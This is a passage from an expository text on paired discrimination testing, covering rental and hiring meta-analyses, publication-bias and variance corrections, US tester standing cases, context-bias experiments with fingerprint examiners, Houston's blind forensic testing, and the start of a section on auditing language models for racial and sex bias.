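In Park and Oh's data, the preference for women in female-dominated jobs was clear only among white applicants. The estimates for Black applicants were imprecise, so a similar preference might exist among them too. Kline and colleagues found a similar pattern for female names, but their experiment is one of the 37 in Park and Oh's data, so the two results aren't independent. It supplied about a third of the applications but had only 4.4 percent of the weight in the average. Park and Oh's method assumes that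 each experiment has its own true effect, which stops one very large study from dominating, so their average describes a typical experiment rather than a typical application.

Meta-analyses can overstate discrimination if researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find it. Park and Oh tried to avoid this by including dissertations and working papers and by writing to researchers who had unpublished manuscripts, but this search would still miss experiments that nobody wrote up.

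Verhaeghe and colleagues used a statistical correction as well. They collected 475 estimates from 114 rental studies in 31 countries. Ethnic and racial minorities received 21 percent fewer positive replies than majority applicants before the correction, and 4 percent fewer after it, with an interval that includes equal treatment. The correction relies on the fact that small studies are noisy. If small studies with unremarkable results go unpublished, the small ones that do appear will show larger gaps than the big ones. The researchers therefore fitted a line to the results,

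ln(ratio) = *a* + *b* × standard error

and used *a* as the corrected estimate. It is the result the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. Where that prediction differed clearly from equal treatment, they replaced the standard error with its square, which usually corrects less severely.

| Applicants compared with the majority or advantaged group | Ratio before correction | Ratio after correction (95% interval) |
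|---|---|---|
| Arab, North African or Turkish | 0.721 | 0.771 (0.722–0.823) |
| Eastern European and other white minorities | 0.850 | 0.819 (0.709–0.947) |
| Black | 0.821 | 0.987 (0.943–1.033) |
| Asian | 0.848 | 0.986 (0.933–1.042) |
| Hispanic or South American | 0.944 | 0.998 (0.979–1.016) |
| Disabled | 0.813 | 0.984 (0.963–1.005) |
| Lower social origin | 0.766 | 0.859 (0.640–1.153) |
| Same-sex couples | 0.958 | 0.984 (0.933–1.037) |

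After correction for publication bias, the gap for Arab, North African and Turkish applicants hardly changes, while the gap for Black applicants almost disappears. This doesn't show that landlords treat Black applicants equally, because the correction may be too strong. Verhaeghe and colleagues warn that the method tends to correct too much when studies are few or their true results differ widely, as they did here. The correction also gives most weight to the largest experiments. If those took place where landlords discriminate less, the correction would treat a real difference between places as publication bias. A separate check, which allows for selective publication in another way, found evidence of a true effect for each of the five characteristics studied. The uncorrected ratios probably exaggerate the gaps and some of the corrected ones probably understate them, but the size of either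 error is unknown.

The gap for ethnic minorities was larger in Europe than in North America, and larger among private landlords than among estate agents. Verhaeghe and colleagues found no decline in the gap over the roughly two decades their studies cover. HUD's own tests found a steady decline in discrimination against Black Americans between 1977 and 2012. The two findings are compatible because they cover different periods.

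*Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, compares hiring with renting using 2,928 estimates. Racial and ethnic minorities did worse in hiring, where their ratio was about 14 percent lower than in renting (a difference of 0.15 on a logarithmic scale), or 7 percent lower after correcting for publication bias. People of lower social origin did worse in renting. Their ratio was about 54 percent higher in hiring, and 73 percent higher after the correction, though this comparison rests on only 101 estimates. The researchers found no clear difference between hiring and renting in discrimination by sex, disability or sexual orientation.

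Devos and colleagues suggest that employers' prejudices matter more because they and their staff have to work with the person they hire, whereas landlords worry about unpaid rent. These explanations are plausible, but the data don't test them. "Lower social origin" also covers a mixed group, including unemployed people, people in working-class jobs and tenants with housing vouchers. Verhaeghe and colleagues note that landlords may lawfully consider how much an applicant earns, but not where the income comes from. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a lawful judgement about who can afford the rent.

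### Deception and other people's time

Employers and landlords don't consent to these experiments, because asking them would spoil the test. The experiments also take up their time. Employers made about 20,000 attempts to contact Kline and colleagues' fictitious applicants, nearly two per job. Real applicants can miss out on an interview if an employer holds the slot for someone who doesn't exist.

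Defenders of testing answer that employers rarely admit to discriminating and that ordinary hiring records can't show whether they do, so the evidence justifies a small burden on each employer. This argument is stronger for a company with thousands of staff than for someone letting a spare room. Testers can reduce the burden by withdrawing quickly, sending fewer applications to small employers and not publishing the names of individual managers. They should also work out in advance how many applications they need, because a test too small to detect a realistic gap deceives people without producing useful evidence.

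In-person tests also put a burden on the testers. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Fair Housing Organizations and Testers (2023) argued that discrimination injures a tester's dignity even though the tester was looking for it. Some testers will be turned away because of their race or disability, and anyone who hires them should prepare them for that.

### Testers in American courts

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused. Landlords argue that testers lose nothing because they never wanted the home. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected this argument in the case of a Black tester whom an agent had falsely told that no apartments were available. The Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available homes, and the agent had injured her by violating that right.

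That decision still stands, but some lower courts now doubt how far it reaches. In 2021 the Supreme Court tightened the requirement for a concrete injury in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a case about credit reports. In *DeBoard v. Ventry Apartments, LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana could not reconcile tester lawsuits with that ruling and held that the tester's injury was no longer enough. Another federal judge, in Dallas, noted in *Bowman v. SWBC Real Estates Services, LLC* that many courts had recently ruled on the question. The Supreme Court could have settled it in *Acheson v. Laufer* but disposed of the case as moot. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Supreme Court Disposes of Case* (2023) welcomed the outcome because it left the older precedent in place.

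Organisations that employ testers must also show an injury of their own. In the Louisiana case, the Fifth Circuit held that the fair housing group behind the tests had no standing. In February 2026 the Second Circuit reached the same conclusion about a group suing a tenant-screening company, in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*. It relied on the principle that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to gather information. Whitford (2026), in *US group-standing concept takes fresh blow in CoreLogic tenant algorithm appeal*, writes that it is getting harder for such groups to sue in federal court. The dispute was about screening software, not a paired test, but the principle is a problem for any group whose main loss is the money it spent on testing.

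Kline and colleagues say it is unresolved whether organisations that test employers have standing to sue. A fictitious applicant can't sue, but an employer who passes one over because of race has, in their view, nominally broken the law, and the results could help to build a case or show investigators where to look. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the employment statute, can bring a charge without a complaint from a victim, and did so about 13 times a year between 2016 and 2019. Employers could also defend themselves by citing a test that found equal treatment, though it wouldn't cover the later stages of hiring.

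### Public money for housing tests

Private non-profit groups handle about three-quarters of housing discrimination complaints in the United States, and HUD's Fair Housing Initiatives Program is their main source of funds. Part of the programme pays for investigations and testing. HUD typically awarded more than 100 grants of $75,000 to $425,000, according to *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups* (Raymond, 2026).

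The Trump administration has repeatedly tried to cut or redirect this money. In March 2025 a court ordered HUD to reinstate grants it had terminated for more than 60 organisations, and another court later stopped it from withholding the 2024 funds. In July 2026 HUD announced that none of its 2025 money would go to private enforcement. It planned to spend $46 million of the $56 million on five grants, including $25 million for a law school. HUD said it was modernising the programme and broadening participation.

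On August 26, 2026, Judge Myong Joun blocked the plan, ruling that HUD had not given a reasoned explanation for it. He ordered HUD to distribute the money under the previous year's structure, according to *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026) by the National Fair Housing Alliance, one of the plaintiffs. HUD had little time to do so because the funds were due to expire at the end of September, as Williams (2026) noted in *Judge Blocks HUD From Upending Fair Housing Program*.

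The ruling did not cover the 2026 grants. HUD's rules for those grants exclude any organisation that received a grant for 2023 or 2024, according to a September 1 letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Al Green, 2026). The plaintiffs have asked the court to set those rules aside too.

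## How equal applicants can produce a misleading gap

A correspondence test makes two applicants equal on paper, but employers also judge what the résumé leaves out, such as reliability or how quickly someone learns, and they may expect less of one group on average. In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out that a gap can appear even if employers dislike neither group and think the two are equal on average, because they think one group varies more in these qualities.

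Heckman and Siegelman reviewed in-person hiring tests that the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, had run in Chicago and Washington, along with a similar one in Denver. In Chicago, only the white tester got the job in 19 pairs, and only the Black tester in 9. The counts were 46 and 14 in Washington, and 7 and 12 in Denver. In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman (1998) argued that such tests can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists. He saw only a slight preference for white testers, since employers treated about 86 percent of pairs alike in Chicago and Denver. But in most of those pairs neither tester got the job, and in Washington employers hired only the white tester more than three times as often as only the Black tester. Heckman's objection about spread is more serious, because it applies even to a large and clear gap.

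### A threshold and two spreads

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, sets out the argument as a model. An employer adds an applicant's visible quality *q* to their unseen quality *u*, subtracts any discriminatory penalty *d*, and compares the total with a threshold *c*:

invite if *q* + *u* − *d* > *c*

Suppose unseen quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, which averages zero in both groups but has a standard deviation σ that can differ between them. Then

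probability of an invitation = Φ((*q* − *d* − *c*) / σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. The top of the fraction is the margin by which the applicant clears or misses the threshold before the employer considers unseen quality.

Now let the penalty be zero and the standard deviation be 1.2 in group A and 1.0 in group B.

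| Threshold compared with visible quality | Group A invited | Group B invited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 above | 20.2% | 15.9% |
| Equal | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 below | 79.8% | 84.1% |

When a résumé falls below the threshold, an applicant can pass only with unusually good unseen qualities, which are more common in group A, the more varied group. When a résumé is above the threshold, an applicant fails only with unusually bad unseen qualities, which are also more common in group A. The same employer would therefore seem to favour group A in a test with weak résumés and group B in a test with strong ones.

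A real penalty can also go undetected. Suppose the employer marks down everyone in group A by 0.2. With the threshold 1 above visible quality, group A's margin becomes −1.2. Dividing by 1.2 gives −1, the same as for group B, so the employer invites 15.9 percent of each group and the tester finds no gap.

The model also needs a reason for employers to decide differently about the same fictitious résumé. They don't see *u*, so if they all held the same beliefs, they would all make the same decision. Neumark suggests that firms may differ in how much unseen qualities matter to them, or that employers may guess at these qualities, with guesses that vary more for the more varied group. Both are plausible, but a belief that one group varies more is not enough by itself to produce the rates in the table.

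The model also implies the usual direction of the error. A group's invitation rate is below half only if the threshold is above the group's visible quality, after any penalty. Most callback rates are well below half, so a wider spread should usually help a group. Differences in spread could therefore explain away the gap in Boston and Chicago only if employers thought that Black applicants varied less than white ones. Heckman suggested that a wider spread among white applicants would fit the in-person results, but a wider spread among Black applicants was considered more plausible in an early theory of statistical discrimination. Neumark's earlier research found no sign that employers had better information about white workers.

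### Recovering the spread from credentials

Neumark's solution is to vary the applicants' qualifications as well as their group. The formula divides improvements in visible quality by σ, so a better résumé has less effect in the group with the larger σ. Comparing the size of this effect in the two groups gives the ratio of their σ values.

In the example with the hidden penalty, suppose a better résumé adds 0.5 to visible quality. The invitation rate rises from 15.9 to 30.9 percent in group B, but only to 28.0 percent in group A. On the bell curve, these rates correspond to a move from −1 to −0.5 for group B and from −1 to about −0.583 for group A. Dividing group B's move of 0.5 by group A's move of 0.417 gives 1.2, the ratio of the spreads. Multiplying group A's positions by 1.2 gives −1.2 and −0.7. Each is 0.2 below group B's corresponding position, and this difference is the penalty that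 the first comparison did not show.

Neumark does this with real data for many credentials at once. He uses a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that lets the spread differ between groups. He applied it to Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, in which better credentials had helped applicants with white-sounding names more. In the version with the most controls, employers behaved as if unseen quality varied 1.26 times as much among Black applicants as among white applicants. The original gap, adjusted for the résumés' other features, was 3.0 points. Removing the effect of spread raised it to 7.0 points, but that estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 4.0 points. The data are also consistent with equal spreads.

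The correction depends on several assumptions. One is that employers invite anyone above a threshold, which is false if they reject some people for being overqualified. *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry* (2020), which studied investors' responses to start-ups, modifies this part of the model. The correction also assumes that unseen quality follows a bell curve, or some other distribution the researcher specifies in advance.

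The correction's most important assumption is that a credential adds the same amount to perceived quality in both groups. This would be false if, as Bertrand and Mullainathan tentatively suggest, some employers stop reading when they see a Black-sounding name. Unread credentials can't help an applicant, so the correction would wrongly attribute their weak effect to a wide spread and exaggerate the penalty.

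Researchers can partly test this assumption by varying several credentials. A difference in spread should shrink the effect of every credential in the same proportion, so the ratio between the groups should be the same for a degree, an award or a year of experience. Neumark found no clear departure from this in the Boston and Chicago data. But employers who skim some résumés might discount every credential about equally, and they would also pass the test. Neumark accepts that passing doesn't prove the assumption, although he thinks such a coincidence is unlikely when there are many credentials.

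He also tried the method on simulated data in which he knew the true penalty. When there was no penalty but the groups' spreads were very different, an ordinary analysis produced false gaps of up to about 10 points in either direction, and the correction removed them. When he made credentials count for more in one group, the correction exaggerated real penalties but did not produce false ones or reverse the direction of real ones. But he had set the threshold at the average level of unseen quality, and he notes that the results are less clear-cut when it lies elsewhere.

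### Ten experiments reanalysed

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to earlier research. They counted more than 80 field experiments since 2000, but only ten tested for discrimination by race, ethnicity or sexual orientation and varied qualifications as the method requires. Six were about hiring and four about renting.

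All seven housing estimates still showed clear discrimination after correction, with gaps of between 7 and 18 points, and most hardly changed. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords care mainly about ability to pay, which an enquiry can convey fairly well, whereas employers have to work with the person and so care about much that a résumé leaves out.

The hiring results were less stable. In this table, a negative gap means fewer callbacks for the group named. The last column shows that group's estimated spread divided by the comparison group's.

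| Applicants and country | Original gap (points) | Corrected gap (standard error) | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, Belgium: any callback | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Turkish, Belgium: immediate interview | −5.6 | +7.3 (8.7) | 0.55 |
| Middle Eastern, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Gay men, Cyprus | −41.0 | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| Lesbians, Cyprus | −41.1 | −49.9 (1.6) | 2.27 |
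| Malay compared with Chinese, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
| Chinese, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Indian, Canada | −5.6 | −10.1 (4.1) | 1.26 |
| Chinese with English first names, Canada | −6.3 | −2.9 (5.4) | 0.84 |
| Pakistani, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Greek, Canada | −3.5 | −16.9 (20.8) | 1.54 |
| British, Canada | −3.1 | +3.1 (4.5) | 0.75 |
| Black-sounding names, United States | −3.0 | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |

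All 13 original estimates showed discrimination against the group named. After correction, Neumark and Rich count six that still do. One of the six is the American estimate, which is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. They conclude that the evidence of discrimination in hiring is probably less robust than it looks.

That is a fair conclusion, but it doesn't mean that about half of the discrimination was spurious. The gap for Pakistani applicants barely changed and the gap for Greek applicants grew almost fivefold. They stopped being statistically clear because the correction made both estimates so imprecise. The Belgian results better illustrate what Heckman and Siegelman feared, because the estimated spreads differ sharply and the gap disappears once the model allows for that difference. The six gaps that stayed statistically clear all grew, so ignoring spread had apparently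 hidden discrimination in some cases and exaggerated it in others.

The Malaysian reversal is hard to believe because it requires employers to think that unseen quality varies only about a ninth as much among Malay applicants as among Chinese ones. It seems at least as likely that employers valued the same credentials differently in the two groups, even though the data passed the test meant to detect this.

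Employers might also dislike uncertainty itself and avoid a more varied group even when its average is just as good. Neumark and Rich doubt that this explains the results, because the group facing discrimination had the larger estimated spread in only about half the estimates.

### When the employer acts on a belief about spread

Neumark regards the part of a gap that comes from differences in variability between groups as an artefact of the test. The tester sends résumés from a narrow range of quality, but real applicants vary widely. An employer who favours one group among weak applicants and the other among strong ones may show little or no overall preference in ordinary hiring. Neumark also says he knows of no legal writing that treats assumptions about a group's variability as discrimination.

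Such a gap may still count as discrimination in law. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, note that American law prohibits statistical discrimination as well as discrimination from hostility, and they define a job as discriminating if its callback probabilities differ by race, whatever the reason. Neumark and Rich quote a federal rule that employers must consider people on their individual capacities, not on characteristics generally attributed to their group. They find EU law less explicit, though it also appears to prohibit statistical discrimination. The federal rule seems to cover beliefs about a group's spread as well as its average, and so does the but-for test in *Bostock*, but neither Neumark nor Kline and Walters cite a case that decides the point.

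Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Neumark wants to measure how employers value real applicants across the whole range of quality. A court wants to know whether race changed a decision. If employers favor one race among weak candidates and another among strong ones, race has changed decisions in both directions, even if the average gap is zero.

Heckman and Siegelman's argument therefore undermines the inference that a gap shows prejudice or that the lack of one shows its absence. It also undermines any claim about applicants much stronger or weaker than those in the test. The test still measures the effect of the cue for applicants of the quality tested. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) similarly treats unequal callbacks as worth measuring in themselves, but warns that researchers can't attribute them to employers' bias with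 certainty.

### Several levels of quality

Testers can address this by including weak, middling and strong applicants and reporting the gap at each level. A gap that reverses between weak and strong résumés suggests a difference in spread between the groups. A gap that favors the same group at every level is harder to explain that way, at least if callback rates range from well below half to well above it. The levels have to differ enough to change callback rates, and they should resemble the range of real applicants. Very weak résumés get too few replies to reveal much, and very strong ones may put off employers who expect the applicant to get a better offer elsewhere.

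A large American experiment shows why testing one level of applicant quality in one kind of job isn't enough. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job ads in 2016 and 2017, assigning names and credentials at random. They measured the gap between white men and all other applicants. In jobs with a lot of routine work, where employers can rely more on criteria they can check, a sales internship narrowed the gap by 4.1 points, and programming and data skills together narrowed it by 3.7. The gap in those jobs was only about 2 points to begin with, so either credential might have closed it, though the estimates are imprecise. In jobs that call for more subjective judgement, the same credentials did not narrow the gap.

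Braun and colleagues explain this with a different model, in which the groups are equally productive but employers judge minority applicants less accurately. An employer who can't tell good applicants from average ones rates the good ones closer to average, so fewer of them clear a high threshold. When the threshold is high, inaccurate judgement therefore lowers a group's callbacks, whereas a wider spread of real ability would raise them. Under Neumark's correction, a credential that helps minority applicants more would be a sign that their unseen quality varies less, while Braun and colleagues take it as a sign that checkable facts have replaced guesswork. Random assignment of the credentials shows that they narrowed the gap in routine jobs, but the contrast with other jobs is only a correlation, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign tasks to jobs.

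Testers using Neumark's correction should vary several credentials independently of one another and plan for a much larger sample. For the American data, the correction raised the standard error from 0.6 to 4.0 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so recovering the original precision with the same design would take roughly forty times as many applications. If the decision-maker gives a price, a salary or a score instead of a yes or no, the tester can compare averages directly, and a difference in spread alone does not create a gap.

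## Giving experts the same case twice

Some decisions have no applicant whose name or photograph a tester could change. A fingerprint examiner, for example, compares two images and decides whether the same finger made both. The images don't show the suspect's race or sex. But the examiner often knows other things about the case, such as whether the suspect has confessed or a colleague has already found a match, and this may affect the examiner's conclusion.

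To find out whether the story around a case affects an expert's decision, a tester can give the expert one of their old cases with a different story, without mentioning that it is a repeat. Because each expert is compared with their own earlier decision, differences in skill or strictness between experts can't explain the result. The studies described here looked for bias towards an expected answer, rather than towards a group. A tester could also look for ethnic bias by changing the suspect's name in the story, but these studies did not.

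### Five examiners and a notorious mistake

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tried this on five fingerprint experts. Charlton supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, he was certain that the experts would stick to their decisions and urged Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, not to waste his time.

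The experts were volunteers with an average of 17 years' experience. Unlike the employers in a correspondence test, each had signed a consent form a few months beforehand, agreeing to be tested at some point in the next 12 months without knowing when. For each expert, the researchers then searched archives for a pair of prints that the expert had judged a clear match in a real investigation in 2000. Each pair consisted of a latent print, which is a mark left unintentionally at a crime scene, and a print from a suspect.

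About five years after the original decision, a colleague asked each expert to examine the pair again, and said these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings, an error that led to the arrest of an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield. This story strongly implied that the prints came from different people. The researchers had chosen only experts who did not know what Mayfield's print looked like. The experts worked with their usual equipment and no time limit, and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

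One expert called the prints a match again. Three now called them a definite non-match, and another decided that they contained too little information to reach a conclusion.

The colleague had asked the experts what the prints showed, so the story about the FBI shouldn't have affected their answers, even though a real FBI admission that these prints didn't match would have made "non-match" the best guess. A court weighs an examiner's opinion alongside the other evidence, and if that evidence has already shaped the opinion, the court counts it twice. We can't tell from the experiment whether the story changed what the experts saw or only what they were willing to tell a colleague, but the effect on a real case would be the same.

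### How often examiners change their minds anyway

All five original decisions were matches, and the story suggested they were not, so any change of mind would have looked like an effect of the story. The researchers did not give experts any pairs again without a story, which would have shown how often experts change their decisions anyway.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 examiners each judged 25 pairs of fingerprints that they had also judged about seven months earlier. The examiners knew they were taking a test, but not that they had seen the pairs before, and they received no background story about the prints. They repeated 89.1 percent of their identifications (decisions that two prints match) and 90.1 percent of their exclusions (decisions that they don't).

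This gives a baseline for the five experts. Suppose each of them had a 10.9 percent chance of changing an identification through noise alone. The chance that at least four of the five would do so is

5 × 0.109⁴ × 0.891 + 0.109⁵ ≈ 0.0006

or about 6 in 10,000. The first term covers exactly four changes, which can happen in five ways, and the second covers all five.

Changing from an identification to an exclusion is also unusual. Of the 265 correct identifications that Ulery and colleagues retested, 20 became "no conclusion" and only 9 became exclusions. Examiners who were inconsistent mostly switched between a definite answer and no answer. The researchers attributed this largely to borderline cases, where an examiner has to turn a matter of degree into a category. If about 3.4 percent of identifications become exclusions by chance, three or more of five experts would make that change about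 4 times in 10,000.

A changed decision is easy to misread without a baseline. Dror and colleagues argued that their result would be serious even if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the additional ones had changed their minds, since roughly 10 percent would still have proved susceptible. But four changes among fifty experts is 8 percent, slightly less than the rate Ulery and colleagues found without giving experts any story.

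The baseline comes from different examiners and different prints, so the reliability of the 6 in 10,000 figure depends on how closely the two studies match, especially in difficulty. Examiners in the later study repeated 92 percent of the identifications they had rated as obvious, easy or medium, but only 69 percent of those they had rated as difficult. If each decision had a 31 percent chance of changing, four or more of the five would change about 3.5 percent of the time, which is still unlikely but much weaker evidence than 6 in 10,000.

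Nobody recorded how difficult the five pairs in the original experiment were, but indirect evidence suggests they were not hard. Before the test, Dror and colleagues gave all five pairs, without any story, to two other experienced examiners, and both judged every pair a match. In Ulery and colleagues' study, a second examiner agreed with a difficult identification only 55 percent of the time, so ten agreements out of ten would be surprising if the pairs were hard. However, Dror's team had submitted the pairs for verification, and examiners asked to verify a decision usually expect a match, which may have made agreement more likely.

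The interval was also longer, five years instead of seven months. In Ulery and colleagues' first study, examiners sometimes saw the same latent print twice, typically a week apart. Their two decisions about whether the print was good enough to identify someone matched 92.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.7 percent after seven months. Most of the inconsistency was therefore present within days. An examiner's training and standards still have more time to change over five years.

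Noise alone probably doesn't explain why four of the five experts changed their decisions, but five experts are too few to tell us how strongly stories affect experts in general. Four changes out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 28 and 99 percent. The story was also extreme, since few examiners are ever told that the prints in front of them come from the most embarrassing mistake in their profession.

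### Ordinary stories and unchanged files

Dror and Charlton addressed both problems in a follow-up, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006). Six examiners each received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, through their supervisor. Each examiner had originally judged four of the pairs to be matches and four to be exclusions, with two hard and two easy pairs of each kind. Four of the eight pairs came with information an examiner might hear in routine work, such as that the suspect had confessed. The other four came with only a request to compare the prints. Like the placebo contrasts in tests of AI models, these four show how often decisions change when nothing relevant has changed.

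The examiners changed 6 of their 48 decisions. Four of the changes were among the 24 pairs with a story and two among the 24 without one. The simplest estimate of the story's effect is the difference between the two rates:

4/24 − 2/24 = 16.7% − 8.3% = 8.3 percentage points

Without a story, the rate of changed decisions is close to what Ulery and colleagues later found. The difference between pairs with and without a story could easily be due to chance. If the stories had no effect and six changes fell at random among the 48 decisions, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least four landing on pairs with a story. Also, one examiner made three of the six changes, and two made none.

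Five of the six changes were in pairs that the examiner had originally rated difficult. The sixth was an easy match that the examiner changed to an exclusion after receiving information suggesting that the suspect was not the source. Noise explains this change less well than the others, but it is a single decision.

The follow-up is better designed than the original experiment, but its evidence is weaker. Settling the question would take many more decisions. If experts change about 10 percent of their decisions even without a story, a tester would need roughly 200 repeats with a story and 200 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent. The tester should also use some stories that suggest guilt and some that suggest innocence. A story that suggests guilt can't push an expert who has already declared a match any further towards one, so the test should include past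 exclusions and inconclusive cases as well as past matches.

### Disguised cases at the Houston laboratory

Returning an old case tests whether an expert is consistent, but a consistent expert can still be wrong. Ulery and colleagues also gave examiners 226 matching pairs they had wrongly excluded the first time, and the examiners repeated the mistake on 30 percent of them. To measure error, the tester has to know the right answer, which usually means creating the evidence.

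The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory independent of the police, has slipped invented cases into its ordinary workload since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff in the quality division, who do none of the testing, create these cases. They take the suspect's name from an online name generator, choose a street address in Houston and give the case a police incident number. Several officers let the laboratory submit requests in their names. To make fingerprint cases, staff register themselves in the local fingerprint database under aliases, then leave their own prints on a surface and lift them with tape.

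Disguising the test matters because people may work differently when they know someone is checking. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on samples they knew to be tests. The examiners in Ulery and colleagues' study knew they were taking a test, so they may have been more or less careful than they are in ordinary work.

By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 test cases and recognised 51 of them. They spotted some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing messily or with the wrong hand. One analyst became suspicious of a crowbar because it had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold one. A firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that the case was a test, although she had never handled that gun. Analysts who spot a test receive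 a coffee-shop gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a test pay a dollar. This encourages them to report their suspicions, but the laboratory can't know how many they keep to themselves.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 disguised cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Eleven examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them, and made 570 determinations. None was unsatisfactory, and no examiner declared a match between items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun.

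That record depends on the laboratory's rule that "inconclusive" is a satisfactory answer if the evidence justifies it. Examiners gave this answer in 225 (40.3 percent) of the 558 determinations for which the quality staff knew the truth. Excluding 29 items, such as fragments, that were never meant to be usable, the share is 42.5 percent.

| What the quality staff knew | Comparisons | Correct definite answer | Inconclusive |
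|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) |

Examiners gave a definite answer for only 37 of the comparisons between different guns. None of those answers was wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8 percent. That figure is approximate because one bullet can appear in several comparisons. A second examiner checked every conclusion, so the results reflect the performance of pairs of examiners rather than individuals.

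If these rates held in real cases, an examiner would usually confirm a link to a guilty person's gun but would seldom clear an innocent person's. Neuman and colleagues explain that ruling out a match is harder when two guns are of the same type, because differences in the finer marks might come from damage or different ammunition. They also made the cases difficult on purpose, so they don't expect the same rates in ordinary work. The uneven split therefore doesn't show that examiners lean towards the prosecution, but a laboratory that reported only its lack of errors would have hidden the difference between the two rates.

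Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, analysed 376 latent prints that a laboratory submitted to its fingerprint examiners in 144 disguised test cases over about two and a half years. Examiners judged 92 percent of the prints good enough to search for in the database. When the person who left the print was in the database, 41.7 percent of searches listed that person as a candidate. The examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but they did make other kinds of error.

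Gardner and colleagues also scored the prints with software that rates image quality from 0 to 100, and the scores were associated with examiners' accuracy. A tester who returns old cases could use such a score to make sure that prints presented with a story are no harder than prints presented without one. Nobody could check this for the five pairs in Dror's first experiment.

### Varying the story in disguised cases

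Houston's disguised cases measure error, but the totals don't show whether bias contributed, because the quality staff didn't submit the same evidence with different stories. If examiners tended to find matches when a suspect had a criminal record, for example, the totals would combine the effect of that tendency with every other reason for a wrong or inconclusive answer. To isolate the effect of bias, the laboratory would have to run a paired test on its own examiners. It would have to choose which detail to vary separately for each section, because examiners in different sections see different amounts of case information.

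The laboratory already varies whether the second examiner in a firearms case can see the first examiner's conclusion. The second examiner ordinarily can see it, but managers hide it in some cases. Hundl and colleagues report that 8 of the first 40 of these blind checks led to a consultation because the examiners had reached different conclusions. Disagreement seems to have been rarer when second examiners could see the first conclusion. In the 51 disguised firearms cases, Neuman and colleagues mention only one consultation over differing conclusions after the laboratory introduced its policy on them in 2018.

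This pattern would make sense if seeing a colleague's answer draws the second examiner towards it. However, managers chose which cases to check with the first conclusion hidden, rather than drawing them at random, so those cases may have been harder. The examiners also knew that the conclusion was hidden, so they may have taken more care. Random assignment would deal with the difference in difficulty, and it would require little extra work because the laboratory already runs both kinds of check.

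Making two versions of a whole case is more difficult. Two analysts in the drugs section once discovered a test because they sat near each other and noticed that their samples had produced almost identical readings. Getting enough cases is a bigger obstacle. According to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), staff submitted one disguised firearms case in each of March and April 2026. At that rate, a single laboratory would need decades to collect several hundred cases. Neuman and colleagues suggest working with other laboratories and giving each one bullets fired from the same guns. They propose this to compare laboratories, but it would also let testers send out the same evidence with different stories and collect results much faster.

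## Running paired tests on language models

A fingerprint laboratory may need decades to collect several hundred disguised cases, but a tester can put that many to a language model in an afternoon. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) analysed 58,080 answers collected over three days in November 2026, and the answers that weren't free cost less than $15 in total. Because decisions are so quick and cheap to collect, the hard part is making the test resemble a decision that people actually use models to make.

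### From prompt to answer

The tester starts by choosing the decision and writing the prompt, which then stays the same for every case. Gao, Jiang and Yan, who tested fourteen models on hiring, used a short prompt. They told the model it was a hiring manager, gave it the firm, title, location and date of a job ad and one candidate's profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, used a longer prompt that described a teaching job and included a résumé and an interview transcript. They asked the model to summarise the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, then give ratings from 1 to 5, the last on whether to hire.

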